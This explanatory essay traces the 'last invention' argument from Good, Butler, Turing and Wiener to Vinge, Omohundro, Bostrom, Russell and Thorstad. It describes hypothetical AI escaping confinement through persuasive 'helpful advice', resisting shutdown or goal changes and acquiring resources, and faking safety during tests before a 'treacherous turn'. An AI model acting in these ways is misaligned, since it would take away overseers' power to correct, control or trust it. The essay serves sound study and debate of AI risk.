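# Can humanity avoid building AI it cannot control? The "last invention" argument

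## What the "last invention" argument says

According to the "last invention" argument, people will be able to build a machine that is better than they are at every intellectual task, including inventing, and will then never need to invent anything again. The conclusion is that people must steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) before such a machine exists, because afterwards they may no longer be able to.

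In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

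Many who quote the passage leave out the proviso, as the philosopher David Chalmers does in *The Singularity* (2010). A writer for Gizmodo complained about this and about the omission of the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wanted the machine to be built soon and to be docile, and much of the later dispute is over what to do if people cannot have both.

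### The terms

Most writers now say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". The term means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain, so that it would beat the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at negotiation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard. It means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and could stand in for an ordinary accountant one day and an ordinary lawyer the next. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, object that the literature often uses such terms interchangeably. The distinction matters here because a person can expect AGI and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

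Control is people's ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system, whatever its aims. A bank that can cut off a trading program within a second controls it, even if the program is pursuing the wrong goal. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what people want them to be. A medical system that pursued a patient's recovery exactly as the patient wished would be aligned even if nobody could switch it off. Good's 1965 proviso concerns control. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had addressed alignment and held that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".

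Control and alignment can each make up for a lack of the other, up to a point. People with full control could correct a misaligned machine, and they would seldom need to correct a fully aligned one. But control without alignment has to last as long as the machine does. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this difficulty: "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

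The harm at issue is displacement, humanity's loss of its power to decide its own future, whether by extinction, takeover or a gradual loss of influence. Even people living in comfort would be displaced if machines made every important decision and humans had no way to take that power back.

In December 2026 the argument bears on practical choices. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and credits the model with a crucial suggestion, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers behind the proof-checking software, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty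 and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models are improving rapidly at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. The gains continue in work such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, but models do worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

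### The premises

Chalmers wrote Good's reasoning out as numbered premises, so that one can see exactly what an opponent has to deny. That version ends with the arrival of superintelligence. Carried on to the matter of control, the argument runs:

1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design its own successors, and the gap between machines and people would widen quickly.
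3. Control of such a machine does not come automatically, and people may find it impossible to add once the machine exists.
4. Nobody could undo a failure.
5. Someone will build the machine unless something prevents it.

Therefore people must steer the development of AI beforehand, or risk displacement.

Rejecting a premise sometimes defeats the conclusion, sometimes only weakens it, and in one case reverses the argument's advice.

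If people cannot build such a machine, the other premises have nothing to apply to. AI could still do a great deal of damage, but people would keep some intellectual advantage over it, and with it a reason to expect to stay in charge. However, a sceptic who denies that the machine can be built has to say which step of Chalmers's argument fails. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such an emulation would be human-level AI. Objecting that the emulation would lack a mind does not answer him, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a machine that behaves superintelligently will change the world whether or not it is conscious.

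Emulation only gets AI to the human level. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI can go further. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in human extinction. The paper points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to outplaying every human in three days. The hardware comparison seems to be the stronger evidence. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times, but people don't learn skills like diplomacy that way.

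The widening gap in premise 2 is a separate matter, and Chalmers shows with a small calculation how extreme it could be. Let a machine take two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and let every successor do the same. The second generation then needs one year, the third six months, and so on. The waiting times add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

within which infinitely many generations would fit. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers grants, and what remains is the more modest claim that machines might pass far beyond human ability in a relatively short time. Even that depends on the recipe not wearing out. If each generation gained half as much intelligence as the one before it (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no number of generations would bring the total gain to 22%, however fast they came.

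An AI system could do all the work of AI researchers without causing an explosion. Tom Davidson separates the two in *Updates from METR report* (2026), a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but has changed position less on whether progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable". If premise 2 alone is false, superintelligence may still come, but slowly. People would spend years alongside machines only a little better than themselves and could test methods of control on them. The danger would remain, because the other premises don't depend on speed, but people would have far more time to act.

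The advice reverses if premise 3 is false. If control came automatically, the proviso would be met without special effort, and Good's opening sentence about early construction would be the better guide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a related objection to its own thesis: once people have an aligned superintelligence, they can use it to solve their other problems, so they need to prepare only for alignment. It would still matter who gives the machine its orders, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence controlled by one government could leave everyone else with very little say.

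Good's own wording gives a reason to doubt that control would come automatically. The machine is supposed to tell people how to control it, but they have reason to trust its instructions only if it is already docile. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes much further in an interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. He likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require writing the most complex software ever made without any bugs, then keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it modified itself. Nobody has done anything like this. But this is an argument against guaranteed control, and people fly in aircraft without a guarantee of safety. Whether a high probability of control would be enough depends on what happens if control fails.

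Premise 4 is that people could not undo a failure to control superintelligence. If they could, they could treat it as they have treated most other technology, by building it, seeing what breaks and repairing it. Yampolskiy draws a contrast with cybersecurity, where the victims of a mistake can recover. Nobody would be left to recover from extinction. A takeover would be nearly as permanent if the machine were as intelligent as Chalmers supposes, exceeding the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The premise looks weaker for a gradual loss of influence, which people might notice partway through and reverse. It also applies only to machines too powerful to stop. People can repair the failures of weaker systems and may learn from them, though it is disputed how much of what they learn would apply to stronger ones.

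The argument needs premise 5 because if nobody would build the machine even when free to, no one would need to steer anything. Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for whatever could keep people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and lists disaster, disinclination and active prevention. Disinclination would make the premise false. Evidence for the premise includes the declared aim of the leading AI companies, which MIRI describes as building AI general enough to do anything a human can do. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also argue that, because of competition, OpenAI or Meta would carry on if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, and China would not slow down if the United States did. Whether the slowdowns that some developers announced in 2026 weaken this reasoning depends on how long they last and who joins them.

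The word "unless" in premise 5 matters because the argument requires rivals who will not stop on their own but could be stopped. Some people who invoke the race make the stronger claim that someone will build the machine whatever anyone does. If so, the conclusion fails, because there is no point in telling people to prevent what they cannot prevent. At most, they could still try to influence who builds the machine and how carefully.

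### Whether, when and how much

Someone could accept all five premises and still not know what to do, because "steer" could mean a permanent ban, a ten-year delay or a larger budget for safety research, which are answers to different questions.

Whether to build superintelligence and when to build it are separate questions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom first considers the choice between launching it at once and never launching it, then the choice of a date. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without one the disease will eventually be fatal. A patient who has decided to have the operation may still do well to wait for a better surgeon. The distinction also applies to actual proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their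 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but as Bostrom reads them, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Delaying superintelligence carries its own risks. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) explains that delay gives researchers longer to work on alignment, but also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, without a superintelligence that could reduce them. On McAleese's account, delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers combined, and to raise it if the danger from AI is comparatively small.

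The remaining question is how much to spend on safety first. Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway, and separates this question from that of an earlier paper, which asked how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth. A person may think that superintelligence should come as soon as possible and also that the world spends far too little on making it safe. But the two questions are connected, because if spending makes the risk fall faster, the best date for building superintelligence changes.

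### Whose interests count

People who agree on every fact about AI may still disagree about when to build it, because they differ on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist now, so a seventy-year-old woman with cancer counts but the great-grandchildren she may one day have do not. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well, so the main harm of extinction is the loss of the long-run future and everyone who would have lived in it.

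Rough arithmetic shows how much the two can differ. If a ten-year delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million over ten years. On the generous assumption that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would lose far more of the people now alive than it saved. If the count also includes the future generations that extinction would prevent, the same percentage point can be worth far more than 620 million lives.

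Even people who don't care about future generations have reason to be careful. Jones gives future generations no weight in the main calculation and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the modelled cases.

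## 1863 to 1965: how the argument arose

Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist, predicted in 1863 that machines would overtake people. Two mathematicians, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, returned to the idea once electronic computers existed. Good proposed how this would happen, with machines designing better machines. Unlike Butler and Wiener, he wanted people to build the first such machine soon.

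### Butler, Turing and Wiener

Butler obtained a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler argued that machines, like animals, had developed from simple ancestors, though far faster. The lever had led to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship, and the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had led to the watch. People did the work of natural selection by keeping and improving the machines that served them best, and so, Butler thought, "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

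Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and did not think this had to be unpleasant. Machines would treat people kindly, but only as long as they needed people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He thought machines that could reproduce without help were a long way off, but he noticed that people already used machines to make other machines and stood to gain from taking this further.

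Parts of the letter are plainly a joke (Butler imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines"), and it ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler writes that if anyone calls this impossible, that proves people are already slaves. But it would only prove that people depend on machines, as they depend on wheat, which does not rule them. Still, Butler had described how machines could displace people without being hostile. People give up a little independence every day because each new machine is useful, and by the time they object they can no longer manage without the machines. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, the letter later became a chapter of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

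Turing discussed the subject on a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he questioned the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He described ways computers might learn and concluded that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). He added that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

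The step from ability to control, marked by "therefore", needs another premise. Pocket calculators are better than people at arithmetic but control nobody. The missing premise could be either that people will hand decisions over to the machines, as Butler supposed, or that people will be unable to stop them.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people might be unable to stop a machine, even one no more intelligent than they were, because it could act too fast. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He warned that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it works. Draughts programs that learned from past games could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. The owner of such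 a machine can in theory criticise and correct it, but may do so too late to matter.

This is dangerous when the machine has the wrong goal, and Wiener thought people would easily set wrong goals. He gives the example of a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also cites W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. His most serious example is a machine trained to fight a nuclear war. The programmers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that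 scored well but destroyed the country.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". When a machine acts too fast for people to control, they have to rely on alignment. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on nobody being able to step in. A weekly count of the stock would have saved the bottle manufacturer. People can build checks like this into many systems, and the argument matters most where they can't, because the harm is immediate or because a rival's machine would act first.

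Wiener's second worry bears on Good's hope for a docile machine. Slave owners, he observed, wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The analogy has an obvious weakness, because designers have some say in a machine's aims, while the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him. But Wiener's other examples are about people choosing aims badly.

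### What Good wrote

Good had worked as a statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two talked there about intelligent machines. By 1959 Good was predicting an "explosion" once people could have a machine design a better one. He expected that nobody would then need to work, and that the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

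Good (1962) described a route to that point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

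The 1965 paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Some accounts wrongly place it in *New Scientist*, perhaps because that magazine published Good's article "Logic of Man and Machine" the same year (described in Toon, 2016, *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*). Most of the paper is about how the brain recalls things and stores meaning, because Good thought a designer would need to know this. The argument people remember it for takes up a few paragraphs near the beginning.

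Good held that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, and he answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that people could build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment.

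The proviso about docility is easy to cut because it comes at the end of the sentence about the last invention. One collection of quotations, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, drops it by putting a full stop where Good had a comma. Good also omits the proviso in the conclusions to the same paper, where he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need to make and gives only the intelligence explosion as the reason.

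Good also concluded that it was "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the twentieth century. They did not, and his earlier guess of 1978 was wrong too. He was more accurate about the machine itself. He expected a very large artificial neural network, a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. He thought people would teach it partly by reward and punishment, and that it would be very good with language. This fairly describes the leading AI systems of 2026. The missed dates show that Good underestimated how long the work would take, but they don't show whether an explosion would follow once it was done.

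### Does better design mean ever faster improvement?

Part of the inference is sound. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best machine people can design. If it is a better designer than they are, it can design a better machine than they can, and therefore one better than itself. So there will be at least one round of improvement.

Even this step is less secure than it looks, because Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", and no single person would build it. A machine could outdo the best engineer and still be a worse designer than the thousands of engineers who produced it together. Its owners might make up the difference by running many copies, but that would depend on the price of a copy, and Good expected the first machine to be exceedingly expensive.

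Calling the result an explosion requires a claim about speed. In a note to the 1962 chapter, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had happened in a science before. Progress could be that fast without accelerating. Whether it accelerates depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which Good's inference leaves out.

A calculation shows the difference. Suppose each machine can do twice as much design work in a year as the one before it, and the first takes one year to design its successor. The table gives how long each of the first four machines would need to design the next one.

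| Work needed for each new design | Years taken by the first four machines | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the last design | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | Ever faster |
| Twice as much | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Steady |
| Three times as much | 1, 1½, 2¼, 3⅜ | Ever slower |

In all three cases, each machine is a better designer than its predecessor, as Good supposed, but improvement speeds up only in the first. Chalmers's four-year series is an example of the first case. Being better at design therefore implies some improvement, but it implies ever faster improvement only if ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

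Humans would not stay superior in the slower cases either. Even in the third, ability keeps doubling for as long as the process runs, so people would avoid being left behind only if the gains shrank towards nothing or reached a limit.

In 1962 Good had considered such a limit, a possible "ceiling" on machine intelligence that would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for storing and finding information. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business can when it grows too large, and whether this might be why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make a human top-heavy, a problem machines do not have. He judged it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. An editor's note to the chapter adds that some scientific problems might be so intractable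 that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

Good's evidence that improvement would stay easy is thin. He offers only two guesses about cost: that a baby Newton would cost slightly more than an ordinary baby, and that ultraintelligence would cost twice as much as human-level intelligence. If he is right, the first steps beyond human ability are cheap. But nobody had built such machines, and his guesses cover only the region just above the human level.

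Engineers have long used a similar loop, in which machine tools make parts for more precise machine tools. The tools long ago reached a precision that no human hand could match. This transformed manufacturing, but precision did not increase without limit, because physics limits how precise a part can be. The comparison only partly supports the sceptic, since people kept designing the tools, and the question is what happens when they stop. Yudkowsky later restated Good's paragraph as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence results from using intelligence to improve itself, and called it an open problem. Researchers had little direct evidence on it until 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began to do a substantial part of AI research.

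### The case for haste

Good wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of the machine, and he saw waiting as dangerous in itself. He gave little detail about the danger in the paper, beyond saying that the machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" and would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind.

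The argument works only if the background hazard is large compared with what people would gain by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war had a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and that an ultraintelligent machine would remove the danger. A twenty-year delay would then carry about an 18% chance of extinction (1 − 0.99²⁰). Even if the delay made the machine perfectly safe, it would be worthwhile only if launching the machine at once carried more than an 18% risk of extinction. Good did not estimate either risk. His opening sentence, read literally, implies that people would almost certainly perish without the machine, in which case nearly any risk from launching it would be worth taking. Few people would accept that now without much evidence, and Bostrom's 2026 case for building soon relies on a different danger, ordinary death from age and disease.

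Good then asked how much money the machine would justify. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". It could cost around $100 billion, if simulating all the neurons of a brain cost ten dollars per artificial neuron. But Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. That was about $280 million at the time, less than a three-hundredth of what he thought the neurons might cost. He added that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

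A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so almost any chance of winning the larger sum would justify spending the smaller one, which would break even on a one-in-a-billion chance of success. This reasoning is familiar from lotteries, and it has a familiar fault, because the conclusion depends entirely on the size of the prize, which nobody knows.

There is a worse difficulty, and Good saw it. He wrote that the machine would be worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. If the loss could be as large as the gain, the expected value of a finished machine is

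q × V − (1 − q) × V = (2q − 1)V,

where V is the megakeynes and q is the chance that people keep control. At q = 50% the machine is worth nothing on average, and below that it is worth less than nothing, however cheaply people can build it. Raising q from 60% to 90% quadruples the expected value, from 0.2V to 0.8V. On Good's own figures, then, money spent on meeting the proviso could be worth as much as money spent on building the machine. He did not draw this conclusion. He reasoned instead from the good chance of survival to a large positive value, and so the megakeynes assumes that the proviso will probably hold.

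Wiener had warned against this sort of hurry five years earlier. He accepted that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but denied that this always justifies "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. However, he did not estimate how much harm delay would do, a question raised by Good's opening sentence. Neither of them compared the danger of delay with the danger of haste.

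### Good's change of mind

Good became more concerned about the risks. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he stressed its dangers as well as its promise and proposed an association to deal with them. Late in life he seems to have reversed the opening sentence of his 1965 paper.

The evidence comes from Barrat, who visited Good's friends in Virginia after Good died in 2009. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend for about thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She then found a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks Pendleton was probably the only other person who knew it existed. Writing in the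 third person, Good recalled writing the sentence about survival "during the Cold War" and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing the machines from taking over, and wrote that "we are lemmings".

This is fairly good evidence. Barrat quotes a written statement at some length, so the wording does not depend on Pendleton's memory, and the award is a matter of record. But the text reached the public only through Barrat, who makes mistakes about Good elsewhere. He says Good was born in 1915 and worked in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, whereas the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* gives 1916 and Hut 8. These errors do not suggest that Barrat would garble a whole passage. How firmly Good held the view is less clear, because he wrote only that he "suspects" it, in a document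 Barrat calls playful.

Good's opinion of people had changed, but in the lines Barrat quotes he did not withdraw the intelligence explosion he described in 1965, and machines that take over the world would presumably have to be very capable. In 1962 he had hoped for a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which he called "a possible route to world government". By 1998 he saw the same rivalry as the reason nobody could stop. He offered no argument that countries are unable to agree, and his earlier enthusiasm is not a substitute for one.

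## 1993 to 2014: why the machine might not stay under control

Good's conclusion depended on the machine being docile, but he did not explain how people would make it docile. In 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that the usual ideas for controlling such a machine would fail. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Bostrom later explained why a machine with a harmless goal might resist people.

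### Confinement, rules and competition

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its proviso, but thought that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

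The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining these machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, and you can send them only a little information. Given a few years, you could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. Three years for you would be about a minute and a half for them. This prisoner is only a fast human, and Vinge expected a true superintelligence to differ from people more deeply, since a dog's mind would not reach human insight however fast it ran.

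Speed alone would not free the machine, however, because its owners could refuse any advice they cannot check and accept only things like mathematical proofs, which a simple program can verify. But most of what people would want from a superintelligence, such as a new drug or a plan for the economy, is much harder to check, and owners who never used its advice would have little reason to build it.

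Vinge also doubted that builders could rely on rules like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought bans would fail for the same reason. Even if every government feared the machine, each advance offered such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else made it first. He offered little evidence for this, and his one example of such a ban comes from a novel. He did allow that people could still choose the starting conditions, which might give them some influence over what followed.

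Russell later popularised a similar comparison, the "gorilla problem", as Envisioning notes in a reference entry. About ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and the two species still share almost 98% of their genes, according to *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024). Yet whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on what humans decide to do with forests, and those decisions could destroy them even if people don't hate gorillas.

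The writer Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this has not given them any say in their future. His reply seems right, but the gorilla comparison has the same weakness as Wiener's comparison with a Greek slave, because gorillas had no influence over what humans aim at.

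### Intelligence without good aims

Unlike Vinge's prisoner, a machine might not want to get out. But Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to have sensible goals. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very skilled at all three and have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

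Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which he gave in March 2008. If the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible, making it more intelligent will help it plan better, first about openings and later perhaps about how to find more opponents. But it still won't have a reason to care about anything except chess.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths exist and would move any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects on more practical grounds that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell answers that it might understand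 this perfectly well and carry on, because its goal gives those problems no weight.

The thesis is only about what is possible, as Bostrom says in a footnote, so it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely. He also thought that a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That was plausible when it seemed programmers would have to write the goal down themselves. It is less plausible now that the leading models learn in detail what people value from vast amounts of human writing.

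The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tested this on one of Russell's examples, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, already far from the best model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that capable machines won't cause disasters by taking instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with real power because, as Russell said of Brooks's argument, knowing what people object to is different from caring about it.

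### From a harmless goal to resistance

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. The chess robot could have these tendencies without anyone programming them in. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to keep running. If its owner reprograms it to play draughts, it will win fewer games of chess, so it has a reason to keep its present goal. With more computers and energy, it could play better and more often, so it has a reason to gather resources.

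Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence". Some intermediate goals are useful for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in a tax return to save themselves trouble later, not because they feel an urge to do it.

A modest goal does not necessarily make a machine safer. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking the count. But it would do this only if checking had no downside for it and it had no other goal to pursue, and a designer could presumably add a small penalty for checking. Bostrom also says that a machine with no easy way to get resources may not try to, and that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

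Some people think these worries wrongly attribute the drives of living things to machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly said that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting the psychology of an "alpha-male" onto intelligence. Russell replies that a machine could try to preserve itself without such an instinct, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he adds that people will supply the objectives that cause the trouble, so the worry does not depend on a machine becoming conscious and inventing its own.

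Russell and his critics disagree less than this exchange suggests, since they agree that the outcome depends on designers' choices. Russell objects to the usual choice, which is to give a machine a fixed objective, because people can seldom specify one completely. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. A chess robot built this way could treat its owner's hand on the off switch as evidence that the owner wants to stop playing, which would give it a reason to allow the shutdown. If such designs work, LeCun is right that people can build machines without the dangerous tendencies, though they would have to do it deliberately.

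Thorstad has a more serious objection. An agent that would find power useful will not necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity has lost everything. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The chess robot is alarming largely because it values only chess. If it also cared enough about not harming people, it would leave their computers alone.

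Much therefore depends on how far the goals a machine learns in training differ from the intended ones. Thorstad grants that they will sometimes differ, but argues that a machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned and harmless. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys turned out to have learned the goal of collecting keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad points out that this was a very simple system, and expects such errors to become smaller as systems train on a wider range of situations. MIRI disagrees, and holds that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

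Thorstad seems right that the general argument does not establish a catastrophe. But the bank example works only if someone gets the other values into the machine and gives them enough weight. Researchers still find it hard to tell what goals a system has by examining its internals, so they can't easily check whether they have succeeded.

Others have tried to replace the examples with proofs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described Omohundro's arguments as compelling but "primarily philosophical", and tried to formalize them. The best-known results come from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. As a simple illustration, suppose a machine can end up in one of five states. One is "switched off", and the machine can reach the other four only if it keeps running. If five different rewards are assigned to the states at random, "switched off" gets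 the highest reward one time in five, so four times in five the machine does best by staying on.

Thorstad shows the flaw in this counting by adding 95 harmless states in which the machine only counts sheep, and from which it can never return. By the same reasoning, 95 machines out of 100 would now choose to count sheep. Nobody thinks this would make AI safe, so the number of states cannot be a good guide to what a real machine will do. Developers do not assign rewards at random either. Turner also softened an early statement of the results in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, because one of the relationships was "a bit tautological". The proofs therefore add little to the case for danger. Omohundro's informal argument survives this criticism, because he starts from a particular goal and works out what would help to achieve it.

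### Passing the test

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained why a machine might pass safety tests before its release and still be dangerous. The excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a closed environment, find that it becomes more cooperative as they make it more intelligent, and release it. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it begins to pursue its own goal. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

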